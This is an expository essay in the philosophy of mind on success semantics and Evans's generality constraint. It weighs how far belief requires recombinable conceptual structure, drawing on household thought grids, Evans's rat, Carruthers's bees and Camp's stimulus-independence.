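# The generality constraint and compositional structure as requirements for belief in animals and machines

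## What success semantics says about belief, and what the generality constraint adds

Success semantics is a theory in the philosophy of mind that explains what makes an inner state a belief, and which belief it is, by the actions it helps produce. According to the theory, a state is the belief that the soup is poisoned if it combines with the agent's desires to produce behaviour that would fulfil those desires if the soup were poisoned. This definition does not require language or a human brain, so it can apply to a gull, an octopus or a computer program as readily as to a person.

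Critics of such an undemanding account hold that a believer must also be able to take its thoughts apart and recombine the parts. Someone who can think that the dog is hungry and that the cat is asleep should be able to think that the dog is asleep. The philosopher Gareth Evans formulated this requirement, known as the generality constraint, in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). If it applies to belief, whether an animal or a machine believes anything depends on how well its states guide what it does and also on how those states are built, or at least on which other thoughts it can have.

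### From successful action to the content of a belief

The idea behind success semantics goes back to Frank Ramsey, who in a paper of 1927 considered a chicken that avoids a certain kind of caterpillar. The avoidance is useful if the caterpillars are poisonous and useless if they are not. Ramsey suggested that one might call any set of actions that is useful under exactly that condition a belief that the caterpillars are poisonous. He meant this for simple cases. As Nanay (2012), in *Success semantics*, points out, he expressly left out beliefs that people put into words. J. T. Whyte dropped that limit in 1990 and made the idea into a theory of belief in general. It has two halves:

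> A state B of an agent is a belief that P if B is disposed to combine with the agent's desires to cause behaviour that would fulfil those desires if P.

> A state D of an agent is a desire that O if D is disposed to combine with the agent's beliefs to cause behaviour that would bring about O if those beliefs were true.

The plural "desires" matters because the same belief can lead to different actions when combined with different desires. Someone who thinks the soup is poisoned and wants a safe lunch pushes the bowl away, while someone who thinks the same and wants to get rid of a rival passes the bowl to the rival. Both get what they want if the soup is poisoned, and that shared condition is the content of the belief.

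On their own, the two halves are circular, since each explains one kind of content in terms of the other. Whyte breaks the circle with what he calls basic desires. A basic desire is for whatever would make it go away in a way that makes the agent more likely to repeat what it did. *Whyte on Desire Fulfilment Conditions* gives an example of why the definition must mention repetition. A pint of sour milk may end a desire for food, but it does not encourage anyone to drink sour milk the next time they are hungry. A good meal does both, so the desire is for food and not for sour milk. Once some basic desires have contents, the belief formula can supply contents for the states that steer a hungry agent. The desire formula can then supply contents for less basic desires, and so on.

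Philosophers have attacked most of these steps. In a 2003 London Review of Books review of José Luis Bermúdez's book on animal thought, Jerry Fodor objected to a closely related account, on which a desire is for whatever ends the behaviour it causes. A desire for salted peanuts is a desire to eat them, but eating them leaves people wanting more. Nanay objects that a person may have only true beliefs about where the cookies are and still fail to get them, because the cupboard is locked and the person has no belief about the lock. Whyte replies that agents also believe that nothing stands in their way. Nanay answers that people can act without any such belief, and that defining it as whatever would guarantee success makes the theory empty. He would keep the theory only for the states that immediately guide action, which he does not count as beliefs. In *Still Unsuccessful* (2018), González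 de Prado Salas argues that the problems remain unsolved.

These objections concern whether success can fix content at all. Even if they all have good answers, the demand for recombination would still apply, because neither formula covers what it requires.

### Whole states and their parts

A belief seldom produces an action alone. A person fetching cookies relies on one belief about the cupboard, another about the kitchen and probably several more, so the success of a single action is not enough to determine what any one of them is about. The standard reply, as Nanay reports it, is to treat whole beliefs as the unknowns in a set of simultaneous equations. Belief B1 combines with B2 and B3 to produce one action, with B4 and B5 to produce another, and with B6 and B7 to produce a third. The content of B1 is whatever must be true for all these actions to succeed, given that the other beliefs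 are true.

To see what this leaves out, suppose an agent monitors a household of four and can register five things about each member. The table numbers each resulting thought.

| | asleep | hungry | outdoors | ill | wet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Ben | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| the dog | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
| the cat | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 |

An agent could have these 20 thoughts by having nine abilities, four for thinking of the individuals and five for thinking of the properties. When it thinks that the dog is hungry, it uses its ability to think of the dog and its ability to think of hunger together. It uses the same ability to think of the dog when it thinks that the dog is wet.

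An imagined lookup-table mind, by contrast, stores each whole thought separately, with no shared parts (some authors call this a "punctate mind"). It has 20 unrelated states, and state 12 is simply the one that sends the agent to the dog's bowl when it wants to feed whoever needs feeding. If both agents would do the same things in the same circumstances, whatever they wanted, success semantics gives them the same 20 beliefs.

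A defender of the theory can accept this result and ask why it should matter how the two agents store the information, if both feed the dog when it is hungry and fetch it in when it is outdoors. The critic answers that the sentence "the dog is hungry" has one part for the dog and one for hunger, and nothing in state 12 of the lookup-table mind corresponds to either. The formula specifies a condition of the world under which certain actions succeed, but not how to divide that condition into an individual and a property.

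The worry grows if some cells in the table are empty. An agent whose only state in the "hungry" column is state 12 feeds the dog at the right times, but it cannot think of Anna or the cat as hungry. It is at least odd to credit this agent with the idea of hunger, since its state could just as well be described as "time to fill the bowl".

A similar problem arises in debates about animals. Donald Davidson argued that nothing a dog does could settle whether it believes that the cat is in the tree, or that the small furry object is in the tallest thing in the yard. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds*, Bermúdez uses success semantics to meet this challenge, and thinks that close study of what an animal can tell apart may narrow down the candidate beliefs. Such studies can show which differences an animal responds to, but they would not by themselves show that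 its states have parts, since a lookup-table mind could respond to the same differences.

### Evans's grid

According to Evans, anyone who can think that a is F must also have the concepts needed to think that a is G, whichever property G is, as long as they know what it is to be G. Clapp and Duhau point out in *Varieties of the generality constraint* that this covers only half of what he meant. Elsewhere Evans places the thought that a is F at the intersection of two series of thoughts, one about the other things a might be and one about the other individuals that might be F. In the household table, these series are the dog's row and the "hungry" column, so an agent that can think thought 12 must be able to think every thought in both.

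The two halves together are much stronger than either of them alone. Write T for the set of thoughts an agent can have, each of them a pair of an individual and a property. The constraint is then:

> If (a, F) is in T, then (a, G) is in T for every property G the agent has a concept of, and (b, F) is in T for every individual b it has a concept of.

If an agent can think that the dog is hungry, the row rule adds the other four thoughts about the dog. The column rule then applies to each of those five thoughts and fills the remaining cells, giving all 20. Even one empty cell breaks the row rule, because the rest of its row is filled. The 20 cells can be filled or left empty in 2^20 ways, a little over a million, but only the full grid satisfies both rules for an agent that has all nine concepts and at least one thought.

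Evans conceded that the generality constraint may be "an ideal, to which our actual system of thoughts only approximately conforms".

Evans also took a thought to be a complex of abilities, so that thinking that the dog is hungry and thinking that the dog is wet both draw on the same ability to think about the dog. His generality constraint therefore requires more than an entry for every combination of subject and predicate, which a complete lookup table would have. To think five new thoughts about a fifth member of the household, an agent whose thoughts share parts needs one new ability, while a lookup-table mind needs five new entries. Some philosophers have built an argument from efficiency on that difference.

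The use of the constraint has also changed since 1982. Clapp and Duhau note that Evans used it to judge theories of human thought. He took it for granted that people think. Peter Carruthers and Elisabeth Camp have since discussed it as a test that a creature must pass to count as having conceptual thought. This use is riskier because a creature can fail the test.

According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, many theorists hold that concepts must be freely recombinable. This requirement bears on belief only if beliefs consist of concepts. Richard Heck, whose view Clapp and Duhau discuss, treats beliefs as paradigm conceptual states and holds that they arguably meet Evans's constraint. But a philosopher could accept the constraint for concepts and still hold that some beliefs contain no concepts.

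### Systematicity, compositionality, and what a part is

Philosophers discussing the generality constraint often use two other terms, and sometimes treat all three as interchangeable. Systematicity is the fact, or the demand, that the ability to think some thoughts comes with the ability to think others related to them in structure. Fodor, who made the term famous, regarded systematicity as an observed fact about minds that needs an explanation, whereas Evans had proposed the generality constraint as a condition that theories must respect. In Fodor's stock example, a mind that can think that Mary loves John can also think that John loves Mary. It may be unable to think that Peter loves Mary if it cannot think about Peter.

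Clapp and Duhau regard systematicity as some version of the generality constraint, which is loosely true. But the examples that Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn gave in 1988 only rearrange the parts of a single sentence, which requires much less than the generality constraint does. "Sally smokes" has no rearrangements, as Clapp and Duhau observe, and the thoughts in the household table have none either.

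If we add a relation to the table, such as "is afraid of", the four individuals yield 12 further thoughts, leaving aside fear of oneself. These form six pairs, for example that the dog is afraid of the cat and that the cat is afraid of the dog. The generality constraint requires all 12 thoughts. Systematicity in the narrow sense requires only that an agent who can think one member of a pair can also think the other, so an agent with just one of the six pairs would satisfy it.

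A system of representations is compositional if the contents of the parts and the way they are combined determine the content of the whole. A constituent is a part that makes the same contribution to content wherever it occurs. Fodor argued that thought is systematic and that compositionality best explains this, so thought is probably compositional.

That is an inference to the best explanation, and neither property guarantees the other. The complete lookup table has both members of every pair but no constituents. Conversely, a mind could have constituents but be unable to combine some of them, so its thoughts would be compositional but its grid would have gaps.

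Philosophers also disagree about what the parts of a thought are. Evans takes them to be abilities, while Fodor takes them to be symbols in a language of thought, an inner code with something like words and sentences. In his 2003 review, Fodor argues briefly that minds draw inferences, and that inferences need symbols in which to frame their premises and conclusions. Pictures cannot fill this role, he argues, because no picture can express the thought that it is *not* raining. Quilty-Dunn defends a Fodorian view on which concepts are representations of a certain sort and having them requires, in principle, no particular mental abilities.

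On that view, a creature might have concepts and be unable to do much with them. This makes little sense on Evans's view, because having a concept means being able to do something. If the parts are abilities, we can learn a good deal about them from what an animal or a network does in new situations, but if they are symbols, we have to find out what is inside it.

### Three settings

Clapp and Duhau conclude that Evans stated a template for many different principles. They formulate it roughly as follows: if a subject has a certain sort of ability to entertain a thought in a certain way, then she has the same sort of ability to entertain, in the same way, a certain number of its grammatical substitutions. A substitution is the result of replacing one part of the thought with another of the same grammatical type. Nobody can tell whether the principle is true until someone specifies the sort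 of ability, the way of entertaining a thought, and the number of substitutions.

The notion of ability can be understood in several ways. Being able to think that the cat is ill might mean being able to think it as things now stand, or under suitable conditions. It might also mean having the underlying competence even if lapses of memory or attention always get in the way. Camp's proposal about ability requires stimulus-independence, the ability to entertain a thought when nothing in the present surroundings prompts it.

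Entertaining a thought can also be understood in two ways. On a light reading, it only requires recognising that the thought is well formed. On a heavy reading, it requires grasping what the world would have to be like for the thought to be true, which people can do less often than one might expect. Clapp and Duhau adapt an example from John Searle. Everyone knows roughly what it would be for Obama to have passed the health care bill, but without some context nobody knows what would make it true that the health care bill passed Obama, even though the sentence is grammatical. Clapp and Duhau object that Fodor's argument for compositionality needs the heavy reading, because compositionality in his sense is about truth conditions, while it is only obvious that human thought is systematic on the light reading.

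A full statement of the constraint must also specify which substitutions count and how many of them the subject must manage. Evans wanted to exclude substitutions that produce nonsense, such as replacing "two" with "Caesar" in "two is prime". Of the substitutions that remain, one might require all, some, or just one. *The generality of particular thought* argues against Evans's strong version and for a weaker one.

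If all three are set at their strongest, the principle becomes unbelievable. An agent would have a thought only if it could grasp, here and now, the truth conditions of every grammatical recombination of the thought's parts. Adult humans cannot do that, as the health care bill example shows, so they would have no thoughts.

If all three are set as low as possible, everything meets the requirement. If a mind need only be able, in principle, to recognise one substitution as well formed, and a thought may count as a substitution of itself (Clapp and Duhau allow this), then each of the 20 isolated states of the lookup-table mind passes. Clapp and Duhau find a similar triviality in Fodor and Pylyshyn's case against neural-network models of the mind. They imagine a "phrase-bookish" creature whose inner language is a list of sentences without parts. Because these sentences can't be rearranged, there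 is no rearrangement the creature could fail to understand.

A useful version of the constraint therefore has to be demanding on some settings and lenient on others, and it has to specify which system of representation it applies to. Carruthers suggested that bees may be unable to combine what they represent outside the hive with what they represent inside it, and that a strong constraint would therefore deny them concepts. Clapp and Duhau reply that if the bee uses two separate systems, the mixed thoughts are not grammatical in either, so the bee's inability to form them is not a failure. That seems right as far as it goes, but if a critic may explain every gap in a grid of thoughts by dividing the grid into smaller systems, then any mind can pass, even the lookup-table mind, treated as 20 systems of one thought each.

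Philosophers hold three main positions on how much recombination belief requires. Some require full recombination, so that an agent believes that the dog is hungry only if it can combine each of its concepts with every other concept of a fitting kind. Others hold that limited recombination is enough, so an agent can have beliefs even if it cannot form some of these combinations. Still others hold that belief requires no compositional structure, in which case the lookup-table mind believes that the dog is hungry just as much as anyone does.

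## The case that belief requires full recombination

The strict position, that belief requires full recombination, seems demanding for an agent whose only task is to feed a dog. The best argument for it comes from Evans, who began by observing that a person who can think about the cat, and can think that the dog is hungry, can also think that the cat is hungry without learning anything more.

### Evans's argument from abilities

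Evans explains this fact by supposing that the capacity to think a thought has the same structure as the thought. As Heck, in *Are There Different Kinds of Content?*, describes the explanation, someone who thinks that a is F thinks of the object a, and thinks of it that it is F. That takes an ability to think of a, and an ability to think of an arbitrary thing that it is F. The argument then goes as follows:

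1. To think that the dog is hungry, an agent must use an ability to think of the dog together with a grasp of what it is for something to be hungry.
2. The ability to think of the dog works whatever property the agent ascribes to it, and the grasp of hunger works whichever individual the agent has in mind.
3. An agent that can also think that the cat is asleep has an ability to think of the cat and a grasp of what it is to be asleep.
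4. So the agent already has what it needs to think that the cat is hungry and that the dog is asleep.

A sceptic will probably resist the second step and ask why an agent couldn't grasp hunger only in the dog's case. Evans in effect answers that such an agent would not grasp hunger at all. It would have only a single undivided response to one situation, like state 12 of the lookup-table mind.

Evans allowed that some representations are not general. Grzankowski (2022), in *Generalized generality and non-propositional attitudes*, quotes his example of hearing. To work out where a sound comes from, the brain uses the speed of sound and the distance between the ears, so it must represent both in some way, but we don't infer that it can also represent the speed of light or the distance between two trees. Grzankowski also cites Martin Davies's example of a creature with a detector for hawks diving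 on beetles but none for beetles diving on hawks. Such states can guide behaviour very well, and success semantics might count some of them as beliefs, but for Evans they lack the structure of thoughts.

The argument has a gap between its third and fourth steps. Having two abilities does not guarantee being able to use them together. Someone who can juggle and ride a unicycle, for example, may not be able to do both at once. Grzankowski makes the related point that even if the content of a thought has parts, a thinker needs some way to access and recombine them.

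Christopher Peacocke, who developed Evans's idea in 1992, closes the gap by building the required generality into concepts for properties. On his account, having the concept of hunger involves knowing what it is for an arbitrary object to be hungry. He restricts this to objects within the concept's "range of significance", those that can be truly or falsely called hungry. If an agent knows this and can think of the cat, its knowledge applies to the cat as it does to any other object in that range.

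Grzankowski replies that having a concept need not require so much, because a separate, general ability to combine concepts would explain the same pattern. But if that ability is separate, an agent might have only a limited form of it. It could have the concepts of hunger and of the cat and still be unable to combine them. The strict position therefore needs Peacocke's stronger claim about concepts, or some other reason why a limited ability would not be enough for belief.

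Evans also described evidence that could show whether someone has separate abilities of this kind. His example is a language with ten names and ten predicates, and so 100 sentences. Wright (1986) discusses it at length in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?* One theory of the language gives the meaning of each sentence separately, in 100 axioms. Another has 21 axioms: one for each name, one for each predicate and one for combining them. Both theories give every sentence the same meaning, but Evans took them to make different claims about speakers. On the first theory, a speaker has 100 separate underlying states, while on the second a speaker has 20, two of which help to cause the response to any given sentence.

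We could tell these apart by looking at how people learn and forget. If speakers have the 20 states, they should understand new sentences made of familiar words, and someone who loses a word through illness should tend to lose all ten sentences containing it. In the household example, an agent that forgot what "wet" means would lose thoughts 5, 10, 15 and 20 together, whereas a mind that worked as a lookup table could lose them one at a time.

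Wright agrees that such data would be significant, but denies that they favour the theory with 21 axioms. One could keep the list of 100 axioms and add that a single brain state plays a part in understanding every sentence with a given name. This is a good objection if the question is which theory of meaning to adopt. It is weaker against the argument about thought, because anyone who adds this concedes that the speaker's capacities share underlying parts.

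### The rat and the poison

Evans's other argument, from a 1981 paper, concerns what an agent can do with a belief. He asked whether ordinary speakers unconsciously believe the axioms of a theory of their language. He thought they do not, and explained why by comparing a rat with a person.

A rat that falls ill after eating a certain food will avoid the food afterwards, and we might casually say that it believes the food is poisonous. A person with that belief may also avoid the food, but they may keep it away from their family too, or serve it to them. They may take a little more each day to build up resistance, swallow a large amount to commit suicide, or take a smaller amount to get out of an obligation. What they do depends on what else they believe and want, so the belief is, in Evans's phrase, at the service of indefinitely many projects. The rat's state serves only the project of avoiding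 distress, and the rat can express it only by leaving the food alone.

Evans concluded that calling the rat's state a belief adds nothing to the report that the food once made the rat ill and the rat now avoids it. Wright, who finds the argument persuasive, calls explanations that appeal to belief "so much idle patter" unless the creature has many beliefs and desires that interact. He says there would be a reason to explain the rat's behaviour by its beliefs if it moved some of the food to a place where an aggressor usually feeds, kept its young from eating the food and slipped some into an experimenter's tea.

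John Campbell objected that some knowledge seems to serve very few projects, such as knowledge of the plot of *Bleak House*. Wright replies that this knowledge too can lead to many different actions as the person's other beliefs and desires change. Someone could use it to pass an exam or to ruin the ending for a friend. So Evans's requirement is about which projects a state could serve if the person had other desires, and a person may have a belief without ever using it.

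This directly challenges success semantics, because Ramsey's chicken is in the same position as the rat. The rat has only one relevant desire, but its state combines with that desire, and the resulting behaviour fulfils the desire if the food is poisonous. The rat therefore has a belief according to Whyte's formula, but only a disposition to avoid a food according to Evans.

A defender of success semantics could insist on the plural in "desires" and require a belief to work with several of them. This would bring the theory closer to Evans's view, but it would exclude the simple agents for which Ramsey proposed the idea. Alternatively, the defender could say that a belief with one use is still a belief, though a poor one, but then must explain why calling it a belief is useful.

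Having only one project also makes it harder to use success semantics to identify what the rat believes. Avoiding the food spares the rat distress if the food would make the rat ill, whether or not it would harm anything else. Feeding the food to a rival works only if it would harm the rival. As an agent's projects multiply, the condition that would make all of them succeed becomes more specific and closer to what people mean by "poisonous". The rat's single project supports attributing to it at most a belief like "eating this would make me ill".

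None of this shows that beliefs have parts. Evans's rat argument requires whole beliefs to combine with different desires, while the generality constraint requires the parts of a thought to combine with each other. A lookup-table mind with enough desires could pass the rat test. Its state 12 could lead it to fill the dog's bowl, hide the food from a dog it wanted to starve, or bet that the dog would soon start whining. Conversely, an agent that could think all 20 thoughts in the household table, but whose only desire was to keep an accurate log, would satisfy the generality constraint for those thoughts and fail the rat test.

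Inference may connect the two demands. Suppose a man believes that a powder is poisonous and that anything poisonous would harm his rival, and concludes that the powder would harm his rival. The reasoning works because "poisonous" contributes the same thing to both premises. Heck points out that people who believe that a is F, and that all Fs are G, tend to believe that a is G, and argues that we can state this regularity naturally if beliefs have structured contents. If we labelled each belief with a number instead, we could still list which beliefs tend to lead to which, but the numbers would not indicate why.

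A mind that worked like a lookup table would need a separate link for every inference. An agent that put its beliefs to indefinitely many uses could hardly store all those links, so its thoughts probably have shared parts. This is a reason to expect flexible believers to recombine those parts, but it doesn't show that recombination is part of what it is to believe something.

### Davidson's network of beliefs

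Davidson also denied that a creature could have one belief in isolation, but his requirement differs from Evans's. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that a belief can be about something only if the believer has "endless true beliefs" about it. For a dog to believe anything about a cat, it would need many general beliefs, such as that cats are animals, that they can move freely, and that they are solid objects that persist through change. The dog need not have any particular one of these beliefs, but unless it has many like them, Davidson argued, we have no right to say that its belief is about a cat rather than the surface of a cat or a stage in a cat's history. He thought that only speech could give us adequate grounds for attributing such general beliefs.

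Davidson's main argument against animal belief adds that a believer must have the concept of belief, and that having this concept requires language. He appealed to surprise to support the first claim. A man who thinks he has a coin in his pocket, and finds the pocket empty, is surprised because he realises that his belief was false. To realise this, he needs the idea of a belief as something that can be true or false. But a dog might expect a cat in the tree, find none and change its mind about the tree without thinking about its own mind. Davidson would have to show that this is not really a change of belief.

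Davidson's network consists of things the agent believes, whereas the generality constraint requires only that the agent be able to entertain certain thoughts, including ones it considers false. An agent that could think all 20 thoughts in the household table but had no views about what dogs are would meet Evans's demand and fail Davidson's. Conversely, a lookup-table mind with enough entries could have a vast network of beliefs, some of them about beliefs, with no shared parts. A dog's lack of an opinion on whether cats are living organisms would not show that it cannot recombine the thoughts it does have.

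Davidson's version, unlike Evans's, also has trouble explaining how two people can have beliefs about the same thing. No two people have exactly the same background beliefs about cats. If what a belief is about depended on all of a person's background beliefs, no two people could have beliefs about the same thing. Fodor and Ernest Lepore took this consequence to refute such a radical form of holism, the view that beliefs get their content only from their place in a whole system. Under the generality constraint, two people can share the thought that the cat is hungry however much they disagree about other things.

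### Whether people meet the standard

Since people have beliefs, they must be capable of full recombination if belief requires it. Most educated adults can think that Caesar crossed the Rubicon and that seven is a prime number. The generality constraint seems to require that they can also think that Caesar is a prime number, but it is not obvious that such a thought exists.

Evans anticipated this and added the condition that a predicate must suit the category of its subject. Clapp and Duhau compare the idea to Gilbert Ryle's category mistake, and Peacocke's range of significance is a similar restriction. If no thought corresponds to "Caesar is a prime number", being unable to think it doesn't violate the constraint. Clapp and Duhau observe that some restriction of this sort is probably necessary if a thinker must be able to form every combination, but that there is little reason to add one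 if a single combination is enough.

Camp objects that limits on which categories of concepts can be combined change as science changes. The claim that space is curved must once have sounded confused, since only things in space seemed able to curve, but physicists now make it routinely. If a limit can change in this way, it probably reflected what people found absurd at the time, and they could have had the thought all along.

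Camp also argues that absurd sentences have consequences that people can work out. If Caesar is a prime number, then a number crossed the Rubicon, and Caesar has no divisors except himself and one. People rely on such consequences to interpret metaphors, such as Macbeth's claim that life is a walking shadow. She sees no good reason to deny that absurd sentences have truth conditions, and holds that competent thinkers can grasp the thoughts these sentences express. Grzankowski agrees that the only reasons to rule out the thought that Churchill is prime come from particular theories of thought.

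Camp's view helps the strict position in one respect. If people can think that Caesar is a prime number and judge it false, they pass the test without an exemption. Exemptions are risky for a strict critic, since someone who wanted to credit bees with concepts could claim one for them too.

Clapp and Duhau's sentence "the health care bill passed Obama" is a harder case, because people can't say what would make it true without a context. Category limits don't clearly exclude it, since a printed bill is a physical object that a clerk could wheel past Obama.

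A strict critic can reply that it is enough to be able to understand the sentence in a suitable context. That seems reasonable, but it makes the requirement easier to meet, and the critic can't then hold animals to a higher standard. If people may rely on a helpful context, an animal that fails to combine two concepts in one experiment might still combine them in another.

Applying the standard to people carries a more general risk. Some psychologists and philosophers think that the human mind is massively modular, or made up largely of specialised mechanisms for jobs such as navigation and dealing with other members of a group. *Concepts and the Modularity of Thought* (2010) argues that minds of this kind, in the versions proposed by Dan Sperber and by Carruthers, cannot satisfy the generality constraint and so cannot support conceptual thought. But people clearly have beliefs, so anyone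 convinced of modularity could conclude instead that belief does not require full recombination.

### Evans's concession and a weaker constraint

Evans conceded that the constraint may be only an ideal, but how much this weakens the strict position depends on what he meant. Grzankowski takes him to be setting aside cases of interference, such as a person who can't form the thought that b is F because of a blow to the head or because the thought would be too traumatic. Heck similarly says that people who can think that a is F and that b is G can "typically" also think that a is G and that b is F. On this reading the strict position survives, because the person has the required abilities but something prevents their use. The system that locates sounds still fails the constraint, because it can't represent the speed of light even when nothing interferes with it.

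Clapp and Duhau find it unclear what prompted the concession, but they think it very plausible to read Evans as allowing that people have thoughts even though they can form only some of the combinations. If that reading is right, the strict position is false of people, and we need to know how many combinations are enough. The answer would also matter for machines if they come close to recombination without quite reaching it.

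In 2010, Imogen Dickie examined the claim that someone who can think that a particular thing, a, is F must also be able to think a reasonable range of other thoughts about a, and to think of a reasonable range of other things as F. She objected to two arguments for a strong version of this claim and gave a new argument for a weaker one.

Evans held that to think about an individual, one needs an "adequate Idea" of it, which involves knowing which individual it is. Sainsbury (2025), in *“Adequate Ideas” and Proper Names*, points out that this requirement is intellectually demanding, whereas Evans agreed that it is easy to pick up a proper name and use it to refer to its bearer. The two claims are hard to reconcile if being able to use a name is enough for thinking about its bearer.

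Suppose a guest at a party overhears that Zephyr is worth a fortune, and has no idea whether Zephyr is a person, a company or a racehorse. The guest can repeat the remark, wonder whether it is true and perhaps act on it, but it is much less clear that the guest grasps what it would be for Zephyr to be asleep, bankrupt or lame. If belief about a thing requires an adequate Idea of it, the guest has no belief about Zephyr, and the strict position excludes many beliefs that people ordinarily attribute to each other. If the name is enough, someone can have a belief about a particular thing without being able to think many of the thoughts in its row of Evans's grid.

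## The case that a limited degree of recombination is enough

The party guest who knows Zephyr only by name can form some of the thoughts in Zephyr's row of the grid, but perhaps not the rest. Several philosophers think that belief requires only this limited ability to recombine the parts of one's thoughts. The best-known defence of the view concerns honeybees. Carruthers (2009), in *Invertebrate concepts confront the generality constraint (and win)*, distinguishes several versions of the generality constraint and argues that the well-motivated ones support the claim that invertebrates have genuine concepts.

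### Carruthers's strong and weak constraints

Two of these versions matter most:

> Under the strong constraint, if a creature can use the concepts F and a to think that a is F, then it could also think that a is G and that b is F, for all other concepts G and b that it could have.

Under the weak constraint, if a creature has the concepts F and a, and can think that a is F, then it could also think that a is G and that b is F, for some other concepts G and b that it could have.

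Carruthers uses "could" to mean metaphysical possibility, which is a very loose standard. The two versions are easier to contrast if we apply them only to concepts that an agent already has and thoughts that it can in fact form. The strong constraint then requires all 20 thoughts in the household table. The weak constraint requires only that each filled cell have at least one other filled cell in its row and one in its column. For an agent with all nine concepts, 122,501 of the roughly one million possible patterns meet that condition, and the sparsest contain ten thoughts. The agent that can think of the dog as hungry, but of nobody else as hungry, still fails the weak constraint.

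In *Invertebrate Minds*, Carruthers argues that some recombination is necessary. A creature with a mind must have distinct belief and desire states that are structured and that have their effects because of that structure. If I believe that it will rain here today, I may decide not to water my new plants, but I will probably decide differently if I believe that it will rain there today, or here next week. My reasoning must therefore respond to the parts of the belief. But we have good reason to think that a state has parts only if those parts can appear in other states, which is what the weak constraint requires.

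The weak constraint is a test for structure, not the whole of Carruthers's account. A lookup-table mind would satisfy it by storing four thoughts: that the dog is hungry, that the dog is wet, that the cat is hungry and that the cat is wet. With all 20 entries, it would satisfy the strong constraint too. Carruthers can still exclude such a mind because its states have no parts, so their effects cannot depend on their parts.

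Carruthers agrees that human thought is fully general, but attributes this to a separate ability, which he calls creative supposition. A child who supposes that a banana is a telephone then dials a number and talks to Grandma. Adults suppose things to see what would follow, and when they do, they can combine any concept with any other. Carruthers argues that supposition would have been useful only to creatures that already had beliefs, drew inferences from them and made plans. It probably evolved after belief, so it can't be a condition of having beliefs.

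A strict critic could reply that the mental states that came before supposition were not beliefs. Carruthers therefore needs an independent reason to call them beliefs, and he looks for one in how bees navigate.

### One belief and two flights

Suppose that a bee has learned that there is nectar 200 metres north of its hive. It can use this information to fly out and to fly home:

| | Outward flight | Homeward flight |
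|---|---|---|
| Belief about the food | nectar is 200 metres north of the hive | nectar is 200 metres north of the hive |
| Belief about its position | here is the hive | here is the nectar |
| Desire | to reach nectar | to reach the hive |
| Action | fly 200 metres north | fly 200 metres south |

The belief about the food is the same in both columns, while the desire and the action change. The smaller parts recur too. Nectar appears in the belief about the food, in the desire on the way out and in the belief about position on the way back. The bee uses the same distance for both flights but has to reverse the direction. If its state were only an instruction to fly 200 metres north, the bee could not use it to get home.

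The bee's state also serves two projects, whereas the state of Evans's rat served only the project of avoiding distress. According to success semantics, the bee's state is a belief that the nectar is north of the hive because that is the condition under which both flights succeed. Evans had in mind indefinitely many projects, but two are enough to separate the information from any single response.

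Carruthers doesn't think the bee simply learned each flight by reward, because a bee that finds a new source of nectar can fly straight home along a route it may never have flown before. He also cites experiments in which Randolf Menzel and colleagues caught bees that were about to leave for a feeder, released them elsewhere and tracked them by radar. The bees first flew the course they would have flown from the hive, then circled, and then flew straight to the hive, or to the feeder and then the hive. To reach the feeder from an arbitrary place, a bee must work out a new direction from what it remembers of the landscape.

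A bee might instead have a separate system for each kind of behaviour, each running directly from perception to movement. Carruthers replies that the bee would need at least five such systems, for tasks such as scouting, returning to the hive and dancing, and that each would duplicate demanding calculations done by the others. This is an argument from economy, so it makes a shared store of information likely but does not prove that it exists.

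Not every insect passes his test. The Australian digger wasp builds a tower above the hole where she lays her eggs, and stops when it is three body lengths high. If an experimenter buries the tower in sand, the wasp makes no adjustment, even though the tower is now useless. Carruthers suggests this may be a case of perception without thought.

### Inside and outside the hive

Carruthers also uses bees to argue that the strong constraint is too demanding. A bee may be able to think that there is nectar 200 metres north of the hive, and that the brood chamber is now above it, but not that there is nectar 200 metres north of the brood chamber. The bee finds its way by the sun outside but by gravity and smell in the dark hive, and it may have no means of combining the two kinds of spatial information in one thought. The strong constraint would then imply that the bee has neither of the two thoughts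 it seemed to have.

Clapp and Duhau object that the mixed thought is not grammatical in either system. If they are right, the bee may still satisfy the strong constraint within each system. Similarly, a crotchet can't be the subject of an English verb, but this doesn't mean that someone who reads both English and musical notation has failed to understand something.

Whether the two systems are separate is partly an empirical question. When bees return from a good source of food, they dance on a vertical surface inside the dark hive, and the dance indicates where the food is. According to Carruthers, the angle between the dance and the vertical corresponds to the angle between the food and the expected direction of the sun. At midday in the northern hemisphere, a dance 30 degrees to the right of vertical means that the food is 30 degrees west of south. Bees can therefore translate between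 a direction based on gravity and one based on the sun.

A bee could convert one kind of angle into the other without being able to think about the brood chamber and the distant nectar together, so translation does not show that it can combine the two. But translation does make it harder to treat the systems as unrelated. Even a strict critic may have to accept that bees have concepts if the systems are separate. If they instead belong to one larger system, the missing combined thought is a real gap, and we have to decide whether a creature with such a gap can still have beliefs.

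### Camp on thoughts that nothing prompts

Camp agrees that concepts must be recombinable but thinks that stimulus-independence is also necessary. An agent might have all nine abilities for thinking about the household but be able to use them only to register what is in front of it. It would think that the dog is wet when a wet dog comes in, and that Ben is asleep when it sees Ben asleep. Given enough time and a varied household, it could have all 20 thoughts, each made from shared parts, but it would lack stimulus-independence because its surroundings would determine which parts came together and when.

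There is a long philosophical tradition of holding that only language makes this possible, since a person can use words to raise any subject at any time. In a paper of 2009, Camp argues that instrumental reasoning, or working out how to get what one wants, is enough. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To choose a means to an end, an animal must represent something that it wants and that is not yet the case.
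2. It must also represent an action or an object as a way to bring this about.
3. Since the animal can't perceive a result that doesn't yet exist, it must use its representational abilities apart from the things they represent.
4. It can do this without words, so stimulus-independence doesn't require language.

Apes and crows that make tools are the obvious candidates. The third step is the most open to doubt, because an animal can usually perceive something that might prompt its behavior. When a hungry ape strips a twig near a termite mound, the sight of the twig and the mound might trigger a habit. The case for stimulus-independence is better when the animal prepares the tool some distance from where it will use it, or long before it can use it. Even then, hunger may have prompted the thought. Independence from stimuli thus seems to come in degrees, as recombination does.

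Camp concludes that having concepts is a matter of degree, and she distinguishes roughly three grades. At the lowest, a creature has representational abilities that it can recombine, but it uses them only in response to what it perceives. At the middle grade, it can also use them to think about absent things, at least when its goals require it. At the highest, creatures with language can form a far wider range of thoughts, including idle ones, and can examine their own reasons for believing something.

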